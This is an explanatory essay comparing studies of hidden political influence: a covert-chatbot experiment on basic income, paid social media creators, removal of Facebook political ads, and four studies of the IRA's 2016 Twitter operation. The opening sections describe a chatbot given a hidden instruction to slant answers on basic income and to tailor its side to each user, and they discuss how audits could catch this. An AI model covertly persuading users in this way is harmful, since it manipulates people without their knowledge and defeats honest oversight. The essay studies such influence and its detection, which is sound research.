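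Fading probably explains some of that fivefold difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but people in the covert group may have come across the argument weeks before the final survey. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, only twice the covert effect. A second survey planned for four weeks later would have measured this, but Velez and colleagues cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small.

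The researchers looked at people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. For this group, the effect among the exposed was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. With a seven-day window, it was 0.087 SD. Fading would produce this pattern. But the researchers picked these groups after the fact, based on what people had chosen to talk about, and they warn against treating the estimates as causal.

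So even fresh covert arguments seem to have been weaker than open ones, and their shorter length does not seem to fully explain the difference. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But people who saw the covert argument at all saw it in an average of 2.7 conversations, or very roughly 150 words in total, and the effect was still only a fifth as large as the open chat's. A remark at the end of an answer about mortgage rates is probably easy to skip, whereas an open conversation requires the participant to reply.

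An earlier trial on the same service suggests that secrecy was not the problem, and that a chatbot with a hidden motive can have a noticeable effect if people spend some time on the subject. The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction about social media and paid participants to discuss that subject. For half of them, it argued that social media is good for mental health, and the instruction let it do so for the whole conversation. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by the end of September it was 0.03 SD and could have been due to chance.

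The researchers offer one more piece of evidence that the messages were weak, but it deserves little weight. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

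### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say that it was trying to persuade them (a difference of 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (0.12 points). These differences could come from a small minority who became suspicious, since a two-point shift in about one person in fifteen would be enough to produce them. The covert group was also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, but their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change.

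Measured in standard deviations, the hidden argument raised suspicion almost four times as much as it moved opinion. For the open conversation, the ratio was slightly over four. If these figures are right, hiding the argument made it less noticeable and less persuasive by about the same proportion, so the company would have gained little by hiding it. The comparison is rough because one group rated eight weeks of use and the other a single chat, and because the estimate of the covert effect on opinion is so uncertain.

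A company that wanted a larger effect could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users would probably like the answers less. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and had DeepSeek answer them again under the open instruction to persuade. They scored both replies with a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Where the new reply brought up basic income, it scored 0.76 standard deviations below the covert one.

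Covert persuasion also leaves a trace in the text, so outsiders can look for it by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits. But an auditor would have to use accounts with different apparent opinions. The chatbot in this experiment argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so its answers might look balanced when averaged over all users.

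### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

Most conversations on the experimental service gave the AI no occasion to discuss politics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday money and work in 4.5%. Divisive issues were rarer. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. About 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, even though they were only weeks away.

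At those rates, someone who has 65 conversations in eight weeks has about an 18% chance of mentioning immigration at least once, and a 3% chance of mentioning abortion. These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to raise each subject. But some people raise a subject often, so the share who ever raise it is smaller.

Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of them, and politics, public policy or social issues of any kind in about 5.75%. Requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%.

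These are shares of conversations, not of people. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate once in the autumn and otherwise uses it for recipes and spreadsheets adds very little to the political share, so these low figures can be consistent with surveys in which one voter in five plans to use AI to look into a race. Popular chatbots also have an enormous number of conversations, and 0.01% of every million is still 100 in which someone asks how they should vote. The researchers suspect that people who raise politics are mostly the politically engaged, whose minds are hard to change. That seems right for those who want to argue about immigration, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has presumably not decided yet.

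### Reasons the effect could be smaller or larger elsewhere

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be for a company. Opinions on the subject should move easily, and there were far more chances to bring it up than there would be for immigration or guns. Participants earned money for using the chatbot, and the researchers changed the service to steer them towards economics. Exposure and its effect on the people exposed would probably both be lower for a polarised issue during an election.

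Other features of the experiment held the effect down. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, although such training made a considerable difference in the British survey experiments. People had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, and the researchers had told them in the consent form that they might see persuasive information. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot cites, or make it lean left or right on hundreds of subjects instead of arguing about one. Auditors would have more chances to catch such a broad slant, but users would also see it far more often than they saw arguments about basic income.

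The participants were unusual too. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited enrolled. Of the participants, 52% were registered Democrats and 16% were Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of registered voters in the three states. It is hard to say which way this biases the result.

### Following creators for five months

Social media creators can bring up politics whenever they like, without needing the opening in a conversation that a chatbot does. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested what happens when people start to follow such creators. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The experiment ran from August to December 2024, a period that included the presidential election.

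Some participants received recommendations for five creators whom software had matched to their interests. The creators came from one of three pools of 20:

- **Mostly apolitical creators** made videos about things like food, fashion or celebrities, and occasionally covered policy.
- **Mostly political creators** commented on the news from a progressive and often partisan point of view.
- **Non-political creators** made comedy, travel or animal videos and the like.

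Others received short text messages and emails about policy instead, or nothing at all.

The mostly apolitical pool is closest to indirect influence. These creators belonged to the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that paid them to make about ten non-partisan videos a year on climate, democracy, the economy or public health. About 20% of their videos during the experiment were political in some way, but only 3% mentioned the Democratic Party and 0.4% supported a Democratic candidate. Among the mostly political creators, 77% of videos were political and 58% covered politicians or parties. (Managers of the Initiative helped to design the experiment and are among its authors, but had no access to the data.)

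Recommendations alone did not get people to watch much, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering a quiz about their creators' videos. The quiz asked only about non-political details so that it would not itself teach anyone about politics. Each quiz group had only about 360 of the 4,716 participants, so the experiment is much less precise than the total suggests.

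The researchers estimate that people in the quiz groups watched about 60 videos from their creators. The median video from the mostly apolitical pool lasted 53 seconds. That comes to less than an hour of viewing in more than four months, including perhaps ten or eleven minutes of political content.

### The result depends on the comparison group

A survey shortly before the election asked about climate, democracy, the economy and health. The table gives the difference in policy attitudes between each quiz group and two possible comparison groups. Positive numbers mean more liberal answers, and standard errors are in brackets.

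| Creators followed | Compared with people asked to follow nobody | Compared with people following non-political creators |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical | 0.05 SD (0.06) | 0.15 SD (0.07) |
| Mostly political | 0.03 SD (0.05) | 0.12 SD (0.06) |
| Non-political | −0.10 SD (0.05) | – |

Mostly apolitical creators moved attitudes by 0.15 SD compared with comedy and travel creators, but by only 0.05 SD compared with no new creators, and the smaller effect could easily be chance. About two-thirds of the larger effect comes from the comedy and travel group becoming more conservative.

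Chmel and colleagues think that the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media, where conservative content was doing well that autumn. Their participants leaned left, so even a politically balanced feed would have been to the right of them. On this account, the progressive videos offset this rightward pull, while the travel videos did not. This explanation is reasonable, but the YouTube histories that some participants shared contain no sign that the non-political group watched more conservative videos. The rightward shift is also only borderline significant and may be partly due to chance, in which case the 0.15 SD estimate is too high.

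The comparison with participants assigned no creators includes the effect of the extra hours online. The comparison with non-political creators is more relevant to an influence operation whose posts displace other posts in a feed, but only if the displaced posts would have resembled comedy and travel content.

The evidence from donations is stronger because it hardly depends on this choice. In January the researchers asked participants to divide $100 between non-profit organisations that were liberal, conservative or neither. Among those who had followed mostly apolitical creators, support for liberal causes was 0.21 SD higher than among people asked to follow nobody and 0.19 SD higher than in the non-political group. The share giving anything to a liberal cause was 13 percentage points higher, from a base of 61%. This result also held after a correction for the study's many comparisons,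 while the results on policy attitudes were less robust to it.

Oddly, the differences in policy attitudes had disappeared by January. The researchers suggest that the donations reveal a lasting change in preferences that their more complex attitude scales may have missed. Months of videos about health costs and fair elections may instead have made those causes familiar without changing anyone's position. Participants were also giving away the researchers' money, not their own, and the researchers paid out only 50 of the allocations.

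An indirect effect would eventually have to appear in votes. Before the election, people who followed mostly apolitical creators were 1.5 points more likely than those asked to follow nobody to say that they would vote for Harris. The standard error was 2.3 points, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting only effects above about 6 points and provides little evidence about effects of the size anyone would expect. After the election, the difference in reported votes was slightly in the opposite direction, and turnout did not detectably change.

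### What carries over to AI-made content

People made these videos, and participants came to trust the creators, rating the mostly apolitical ones as more trustworthy than the political or non-political ones. Chmel and colleagues conclude that creators who rarely discuss politics persuade more per political video, because they got similar results with far fewer political videos. The trust ratings are good evidence for part of this conclusion, but the per-video calculation isn't, because it relies on two effects that are hard to distinguish from zero when compared with people asked to follow nobody.

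The scripts are the part a language model could most easily replace. The Initiative already supplied creators with topics and checked their facts, and a model could draft the scripts for a real person to read out. There is no obvious reason why viewers would respond differently if they did not know a model had written them. An operator who used an invented person instead would have to build her audience from nothing, and could not pay followers $20 a fortnight to watch. The IRA's "Army of Jesus" page shows that an anonymous operator can build an audience with harmless posts and introduce politics later, but most of the agency's pages never built one.

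Viewers might also trust a synthetic presenter less once they learned she was synthetic. The creator experiment had no such presenter, so it cannot show how much of the effect depended on the creators' real faces and histories.

### Removing political ads

Political ads are a useful benchmark because campaigns spend so much on them. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates, campaign donations, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. There was also no detectable effect on these outcomes when Democrats and Republicans were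 analysed separately.

This experiment mainly tested ordinary campaigning, not indirect influence. Fundraising ads were the most common kind, and most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters. Presidential campaign ads naturally promote their candidate or attack the other one. The researchers removed political ads as a group, so the result does not show the separate effect of ads about crime or immigration that didn't name anyone. Those ads could have worked better or worse than the rest without changing the overall finding.

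In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, the researchers calculated the largest effects consistent with their data. An extra $1,000 of online ads for a party could have produced at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched. Television ads produce about 6 votes per $1,000, according to earlier research. The online ads could therefore have won more votes per dollar than television ads, and the researchers accept that they may have been worth buying.

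The ceiling gives some sense of scale for 2016. The IRA spent about $100,000 on Facebook ads over two years. If those ads worked no better per dollar than party ads did in 2020, they gained at most 3,000 net votes nationwide. This limit is generous because more than half of the views came after the election. But it is only a rough guide, because the IRA used the ads largely to recruit followers, and the limit doesn't count the effect of the unpaid posts those followers went on to read.

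### The three experiments side by side

| | Covert chatbot | Mostly apolitical creators | Political ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Velez and colleagues | Chmel and colleagues | Allcott and colleagues |
| Dose per person | 1.2 conversations that argued the assigned side | About 60 videos, of which about 12 were political | About 140 ads |
| Relationship with the source | A chatbot used for a month beforehand | Creators whom viewers came to rate as trustworthy | Mostly the viewer's own party |
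| Duration | 8 weeks | About 10 weeks before the election survey, over 4 months in all | 6 weeks |
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 SD on basic income | 0.05 or 0.15 SD on policy, depending on the comparison | None detected on candidates or polarisation |

The figure of 140 ads comes from Chmel and colleagues, who describe them as mostly from the viewer's own side.

People changed least in the experiment that showed them the most content. The most likely reason is that the ads told partisans to support candidates they already supported and had heard about for years, while the chatbot argued against people's existing opinions on a subject they had rarely thought about. The policy videos fell somewhere in between. The number of items people saw is therefore a poor predictor of influence, and it is all that the 2016 reach figures measure.

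Trust may matter, but the evidence is weak. In the creator experiment, effects were larger among people who felt closer to their creators, but the researchers measured closeness after the videos had begun to influence them. In the chatbot experiment, people who had trusted the service beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the rest by 0.021 SD, a difference that could well be due to chance. Researchers would have to randomise trust itself to settle the question, for example by giving the same hidden instruction to a chatbot that people have used for a year and to one they started using last week.

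Two of the experiments added content, while the third removed ads for the last six weeks of a long campaign. People in the third experiment who stopped seeing ads had already seen months of them, and they still had television, news and friends who saw the ads. A new source of arguments on an unfamiliar issue could have a larger effect than those six weeks of ads, even if the arguments were no better made than the ads.

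## Did the Russian Twitter operation of 2016 change attitudes or votes?

The best-known observational studies of the IRA's effect concern Twitter, because Twitter published the tweets of the IRA accounts it found and gave some researchers the data to identify users who had interacted with them. One team compared weekly retweets with opinion polls. Two others surveyed individual users repeatedly, and a fourth examined what happened on IRA staff holidays.

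All four teams studied the tweets as a whole, so their results do not separate the effect of a tweet about police violence from that of a tweet attacking Clinton. The results mostly concern content about divisive issues, because only about 6% of the tweets named Clinton or Trump.

### Retweets and opinion polls

In *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), Damian Ruck and his team at the University of Tennessee compared the candidates' weekly poll numbers with the number of retweets and likes that IRA tweets received. They used vector autoregression, a method for testing whether one series helps to predict another. In its simplest form, it estimates an equation like this:

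Trump's polls this week = a + b × his polls last week + c × IRA retweets last week + error

If c is reliably different from zero, last week's retweets improve the prediction. Economists call this Granger causality, a confusing name because the test only measures prediction. The team found that 25,000 more retweets in a week, or about ten more per tweet, preceded a rise of about one percentage point in Trump's polls. Retweets did not predict a rise or fall in Clinton's polls.

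One thing can predict another without causing it if both have the same cause and the first responds faster. After a terrorist attack, people retweet angry posts about immigration the same evening, but pollsters need several days to interview people and publish the results. The retweets would come before any change in the polls even if they changed nobody's mind.

The Republican convention, which opened on 18 July 2016, may explain why retweets and Trump's support both peaked in the week of 14 July. Candidates usually gain support around their conventions, as Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase* (2019) points out. The poll figures are also doubtful. The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn’t demonstrably push Trump’s poll numbers higher* (2019) found that Trump reached about 44% in the team's data that week, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight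 never put him above 38.3% between 7 and 21 July. The team seem to have averaged every poll on the site, including many from one series that consistently overstated his support.

Ruck's team tried to rule out a common cause by controlling for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account. The IRA's retweets still predicted his poll numbers, and did so better than his own account did. The check is sensible because it captures some of the general enthusiasm for Trump, but it leaves out news coverage, which the team acknowledged they could not easily measure.

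The number of tweets the IRA sent did not predict Trump's poll numbers. Only the number of retweets did, and there was weak evidence that the IRA tweeted more after Trump had risen in the polls. IRA staff decided how much to tweet, but the retweeting was mostly up to other users, who may have retweeted more in some weeks because Trump's supporters were already excited. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), which defends the research, concludes instead that Russian tweets mattered only when people fell for them and passed them on, and the data fit both explanations.

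The size of the relationship is another reason for doubt. About 137 million people voted in 2016, so a gain of one percentage point for every 25,000 retweets is roughly 1.4 million voters, or 55 per retweet. Ruck's team also thought it unlikely that 25,000 retweets could have this effect "in isolation". The IRA's most retweeted tweet before the election, which apparently concerned race, came from an account posing as a liberal Black woman. It got 97,498 retweets, which at the same rate would have been worth almost four points to Trump.

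The published paper describes the analysis as a test of "prediction, not causality". Ruck went further in an article for general readers, writing that his research suggests the trolls helped shift opinion towards Trump, though he added that nobody knows whether the shift decided the election. The evidence supports only the paper's more modest description, because national averages can't show whether the people who changed their minds had seen any of the tweets.

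### Users who met the IRA in late 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied individuals instead. They already had two surveys from an experiment on a different subject, conducted in October and November 2017 with 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter then gave them its list of 4,256 IRA accounts, which they used to find respondents who had interacted with one between the surveys. Interacting included liking or retweeting an IRA tweet, following an IRA account, or following someone who mentioned one.

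The researchers measured six things before and after:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- how they would feel about having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

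None of the six measures changed detectably among people who had interacted with the IRA, compared with similar people who hadn't. The researchers also used their statistical method to look for subgroups with unusual effects and found no substantial differences.

The main weakness is that only 44 people interacted with an IRA account for the first time during that month. By the sample-size arithmetic given earlier, a simple comparison of these 44 people with the 1,106 others would have 80% power only for effects of about 0.43 SD or more. Surveying the same people twice lowers that threshold. If their answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.9, it would fall to about 0.19 SD, which is still more than five times the effect of eight weeks with the covert chatbot.

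Timing is a further problem. By late 2017 Twitter had closed many of the IRA's accounts, and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to 100. The main analysis also left out anyone who had interacted with the IRA before October, so the 44 people had gone through the whole 2016 campaign without a recorded interaction. They may have been harder to reach or less interested than those who had interacted earlier.

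The researchers also obtained earlier and later answers from the survey company, YouGov, covering February 2016 to April 2018. This gave them 213 people who had interacted with the IRA at least once, 67 of whom had done so three times or more. They again found no effect, but the only question YouGov had asked consistently was where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. The scale could therefore miss changes on particular issues, so someone could become much more hostile to immigration and still choose "conservative" both times.

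Some of the comparison group had probably seen IRA tweets too. Twitter had deleted retweets of the IRA along with the original tweets, so Bail and colleagues could not count people who saw an IRA tweet through a friend's retweet. They judged from a sensitivity analysis that this was unlikely to matter. But Eady and colleagues later found that retweets by ordinary users accounted for 75% to 80% of exposure to IRA tweets by election day in 2016. If the same was true in 2017, the comparison group contained many exposed people, which would make any effect look smaller.

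Bail and colleagues' evidence on who interacted with the IRA is more useful. These were mostly people with a strong interest in politics who followed accounts on their own side, and even for them the IRA made up about 0.1% of what they liked, mentioned and retweeted. So small a share is unlikely to have changed views they already held firmly.

### Timelines and surveys from the campaign itself

For a study by Eady and colleagues, YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times from April 2016 to just before the election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election by the accounts these users followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as state-backed.

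Respondents had about 787,000 potential exposures to state-backed accounts, 86% of them to Russian ones. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the Russian exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure to news posts was much more evenly spread, with the top 1% accounting for only 24%.

One percent of this sample is 15 people, and the published totals imply that each of them had more than 30,000 IRA posts in their timeline, or well over 100 a day. Most of the others had almost none. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about 4 IRA posts a day in their timeline, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none in any week of that month.

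These averages are good evidence that the IRA was a minor source of political content for most users. They are weaker evidence about the 15 most exposed users, whose timelines contained about as many IRA posts as the average timeline had news posts. If the IRA strongly influenced a few heavy readers, a sample of 1,496 would contain too few of them to detect the effect.

To handle this unevenness, the researchers measured exposure in two ways. One recorded whether any IRA post had appeared in a person's timeline. The other added one to the number of IRA posts in the timeline and took the logarithm, so a person with 30,000 posts in their timeline scores about 15 times as high as a person with one. The results were similar with both measures, and also when the researchers looked at whether people followed an IRA account.

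### What happened to opinions

The surveys asked about people's general ideology and, on scales from 0 to 100, about eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims entering the country. The researchers measured how much each person's answers changed between April and October, and whether they changed more among people with more exposure. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the influence of traits that stay the same, such as a lifelong conservative outlook.

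It does not remove the influence of things that change. A man who becomes angry about immigration in July may start following angrier accounts, which retweet the IRA, and may move towards Trump for reasons unrelated to the retweets. That would make the IRA look more effective than it was. The April survey also came more than two years after the IRA started tweeting at Americans, so the first set of answers already reflected any effect the tweets had had by then.

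Respondents also said where they thought Trump and Clinton stood on each issue, and the researchers measured perceived polarisation as the distance between the two positions. Nine questions, two kinds of outcome and two measures of exposure gave 36 estimates. Two of these were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither pointed towards more polarisation.

### What an equivalence test can rule out

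A statistically insignificant result may only mean that the study was too small, so Eady and colleagues also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size.

The researchers chose a limit of 0.2 SD and tested whether the data were incompatible with an effect that large or larger, first towards Trump and then towards Clinton. If both tests succeed, the effect must lie between the two limits, apart from the usual chance of error. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval fits between −0.2 and 0.2.

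For example, an estimate of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.05 has a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.13. It would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 0.2 SD but fail one with a limit of 0.1 SD. Passing the test therefore shows that the effect is smaller than the chosen limit, not that there is no effect.

Of the 18 outcomes for opinions and perceived polarisation, 17 passed. This matters because many people had assumed the IRA's influence was enormous. An effect of 0.36 SD, which Velez and colleagues found for one open conversation with a chatbot, would have shown up.

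But people familiar with political persuasion would expect effects much smaller than this limit of 0.2 SD. Eady and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment on issue ads that found effects of about 0.01 SD, a twentieth of the limit. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.034 SD. If the IRA's tweets had moved opinion by the same amount, this study would have been very unlikely to detect it.

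A stricter test would need many more people. About 63% of respondents had at least one IRA post in their timeline. If a new study had the same split and the true effect were zero, it would need about 15,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects above 0.05 SD. Researchers would also have to link each respondent to a complete Twitter timeline.

### Movements in opposite directions

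The researchers scored every answer by whether it was closer to Trump's position or Clinton's. That is a sensible way to test whether the IRA helped Trump but a poor way to test whether it drove Americans apart, because opposite movements among conservative and liberal readers would cancel out in the average.

The IRA wrote for both sides and reached both. Freelon and Lokot (2020), in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, found that the genuine users who interacted with its accounts came from across the spectrum. The measure of perceived polarisation could miss voters moving apart, because it records how far apart people think the candidates are, and voters' own views can diverge without changing where they think Trump and Clinton stand.

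Opposite effects are less likely to cancel out among strong Republicans, who had the heaviest exposure. The researchers found no similar concentration among strong Democrats, so the estimates based on the number of posts depend mostly on conservatives, who would presumably have moved in one direction if they moved at all. Cancelling could be a bigger problem in the yes-or-no comparison, because it counts lightly exposed liberals as much as heavily exposed conservatives.

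Bail and colleagues scored answers so that a liberal becoming more liberal and a conservative becoming more conservative both counted as more polarisation, which kept these opposite shifts from cancelling out. They found no increase in polarisation, but their study had only 44 exposed people and took place a year after the election. A team with Eady and colleagues' data could score the answers the same way or estimate the effect separately for each party.

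### The estimated effect on votes

To look for an effect on votes, the researchers compared each person's preference between Clinton and Trump in April with their reported vote in November. Someone who moved from preferring Clinton to voting for Trump scored +1, someone who moved the other way scored −1, and everyone else scored 0. They then used their model to estimate how different the scores would have been if nobody had seen an IRA post.

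The difference was −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78), which would mean a tiny gain for Clinton. A broader measure, which also counted people who abandoned their April choice for a third party or did not vote, gave −0.4. The broader measure matters because the IRA could have helped Trump by discouraging Clinton's supporters.

The slightly negative estimate probably doesn't mean that the tweets backfired. Someone who already preferred Trump in April could score 0 or −1 but never +1, and strong Republicans had the most exposure. That alone could push the estimate below zero. The researchers got much the same result from a model that accounted for each person's April preference, so this bias may not be serious.

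Eady and colleagues compare the top of their interval with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points, but Wisconsin is still the right comparison because Clinton needed Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to become president.

The comparison needs two adjustments, however. Each voter who switches moves the margin by two votes, and the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about 51 million people by the researchers' calculation. If 0.78% of them, or about 400,000 people, switched from Clinton to Trump, the national margin would move by about 800,000 votes, or 0.6 points. If the effect was the same in every state, even the shift implied by this high estimate would not have changed the result in Wisconsin, although it would have come fairly close.

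Direct exposure to IRA tweets probably did not decide the election. But the researchers say they cannot be confident their estimates are causal, and the study doesn't cover Facebook, Instagram, or the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democrats. Other research examines Facebook ads and turnout.

### Days off in St Petersburg

The fourth study, *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022), uses Russian public holidays as a natural experiment instead of comparing exposed people with unexposed ones. IRA staff had these holidays off, and most of the holidays have no significance in the US. If the tweets were helping Trump, his party's prospects should have dipped a little on those days.

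The researchers first showed, convincingly, that holidays reduced the tweeting. They took 2.9 million English-language tweets from the IRA's accounts and counted those sent between 9am and 9pm Russian time, when the day shift worked. The number fell by 35% on holidays such as Victory Day (9 May) and Russia Day (12 June), with no decline in the days beforehand. The staff also tweeted slightly less when St Petersburg was cold, though local hockey matches made no difference.

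The researchers then looked for a matching change in American politics. Polls are too infrequent to show daily changes, so the researchers used PredictIt, a betting market where people trade contracts that pay out if a given candidate wins. A contract's price gives a rough probability of winning. On Russian holidays, the Republicans' chances were 0.9 percentage points lower than on surrounding days, and the Democrats' were 0.9 to 1.0 points higher. (The paper also gives these as changes of 1.7% and 2.1% relative to the average price.) A smaller market run from Iowa showed a similar pattern.

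Only American citizens could trade on PredictIt, so Russian traders taking the day off cannot explain the result. American holidays had no effect on the odds. The researchers also looked at the 2020 election odds, stock prices and a measure of how happy English-language tweets sound, and found no effect of Russian holidays on any of them. They interpret this as a sign that the trolling had a targeted effect, but the same pattern would appear if the 2016 result were a coincidence.

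### Fifteen holidays

Attributing the change in odds to the holidays assumes that nothing else moved the odds on those days. With only 15 holidays, unrelated events may not average out as they would over a century, even though American news doesn't follow the Russian calendar. In 2016, the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando happened on Russia Day, and Michigan held its presidential primaries on International Women's Day. If the odds fell by six points on one of the 15 days for an unrelated reason, the average would fall by 0.4 points, nearly half the effect.

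The 15 holidays are not fully separate events either. The researchers compared each holiday with the days around it in a 21-day window, and some windows overlap, such as those for 1 May and 9 May and those for 23 February and 8 March. The dates fall into only nine separate periods. The result remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted their standard errors for the small number of holidays, but it still rests on those few holidays.

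The dates of the holidays are a bigger problem. Seven of the 15 came before Trump announced his candidacy on 16 June 2015, so less pro-Trump tweeting cannot explain a fall in Republican odds on those days. The IRA might already have been hurting the Democrats in other ways, but that is a different explanation from the one the researchers emphasise. The last holiday in the analysis was 12 June 2016, because the data ended too soon after 4 November to include that holiday. The study therefore has no holiday from the final five months of the campaign, when Eady and colleagues found that IRA activity was highest.

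(The total of 15 seems to include New Year's Day, although the paper says elsewhere that the researchers left it out because Americans celebrate it too. Their results were stronger without the January holidays.)

### Why there is no effect per tweet

Dividing the change in odds by the change in tweets would give an effect per tweet. Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate, and it is the same calculation as dividing an assignment effect by a difference in exposure. Almond and colleagues chose, with good reason, not to publish such an estimate as a causal result.

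The division works only if the holiday affected the odds solely through the tweets that the researchers counted, which is the exclusion restriction again. IRA staff who had the day off were also not posting on Facebook or Instagram, and Twitter probably never caught some of the Russian accounts on its platform. Government hackers may have rested too, since a security company had noticed in 2015 that one group it linked to the Russian state seemed to stop work on Russian holidays. Dividing by the counted tweets would attribute the effects of all this other activity to those tweets.

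The effect of the holiday does not depend on that assumption. If the other assumptions hold, it is the effect of whatever Russians did less of on those days. Almond and colleagues roughly extrapolate that if a 35% fall in trolling moved the odds by about one point, removing all of it might have moved them by about three.

### From odds to votes

A one-point change in the odds can correspond to a much smaller change in the vote. Suppose traders expect a tied election, and their forecasts of the final margin are typically wrong by 4 points (one standard deviation). If the leading party's expected margin rises from zero to 0.1 points, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Under these assumptions, the holiday effect on the odds corresponds to less than 0.1 points in the expected margin. More than a year before an election, when the typical error might be 10 points, it would correspond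 to about 0.2 points.

It isn't clear that the odds reflected voters at all. Traders could not have learned within hours that a quiet day on Twitter had changed people's minds, because no poll was that fast. They may have been influenced by their own feeds, where Trump's supporters looked a little less numerous than usual. If so, the study measured the trolling's effect on a small group of gamblers. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) also reports that research by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang on the 2024 election markets found reasons for caution about the value of their prices.

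### Which of the findings conflict

The table shows the three results on candidates as changes in the national margin. Positive numbers are changes in Trump's favour. The conversions are rough, and the figures for Ruck's team and for Almond and colleagues are valid only if the relationships they found were causal. Bail and colleagues did not measure votes.

| Study | Published result | Approximate change in the margin, in points |
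|---|---|---|
| Ruck | 1 point in the polls for every 25,000 extra weekly retweets | 1 for every 25,000 retweets |
| Eady and colleagues | −0.18% of Twitter users (−1.15 to 0.78) | −0.1 (−0.9 to 0.6) |
| Almond and colleagues | About 3 points in the odds from all trolling | 0.3 to 0.8 |

The results from Ruck's team and from Eady and colleagues would conflict if both were causal. In Ruck's data, Trump's support was about six points above its average when the IRA's tweets were most popular. An effect of even one or two points would lie outside Eady and colleagues' interval, unless most of it occurred among people who did not use Twitter. The results do not conflict if the retweets only predicted the polls, which is the better reading because Eady and colleagues knew which individuals had IRA posts in their timelines and Ruck's team did not.

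Ruck has suggested that the trolls mobilised conservatives without reducing Clinton's support. Eady and colleagues' main measure would not detect this, because a conservative who preferred Trump in April and voted for him scores 0. Their broader measure should detect it, because conservatives who did not vote score −1. The estimate on that measure, −0.4 points, does not support Ruck's suggestion.

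The results of the holiday study and Eady and colleagues' study are compatible. An effect of 0.3 points on the margin lies well inside Eady and colleagues' interval, and so does zero. Publicity has made the disagreement look sharper than it is. Columbia SIPA, the school where the holiday study originated, announced that the study supported the inference that Russian interference hurt the Democrats' chance of winning. Eady and colleagues' research centre wrote in its online summary that the Russian accounts "didn’t change attitudes or voting behavior". Neither study is precise enough to support such statements. In their 2020 working paper, Almond and colleagues called their finding on the odds "suggestive evidence", which seems about right.

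Other studies that report effects of the IRA measured online activity rather than attitudes or votes. Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Twitter Users’ Behavior Before and After Contact*, found changes in how often people tweeted, and in their tone, in the year after an IRA account first contacted them, but did not claim that the contact caused these changes. Gallacher and Heerdink, in *Measuring the Effect of Russian Internet Research Agency Information Operations*, found that IRA activity affected later conversations among genuine users on Twitter and Reddit. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) uses a version of Ruck's method to study whether activity in one group of Twitter users helps predict activity in another. People can argue more, or more angrily, without changing their opinions or votes, so these findings don't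 contradict the surveys.

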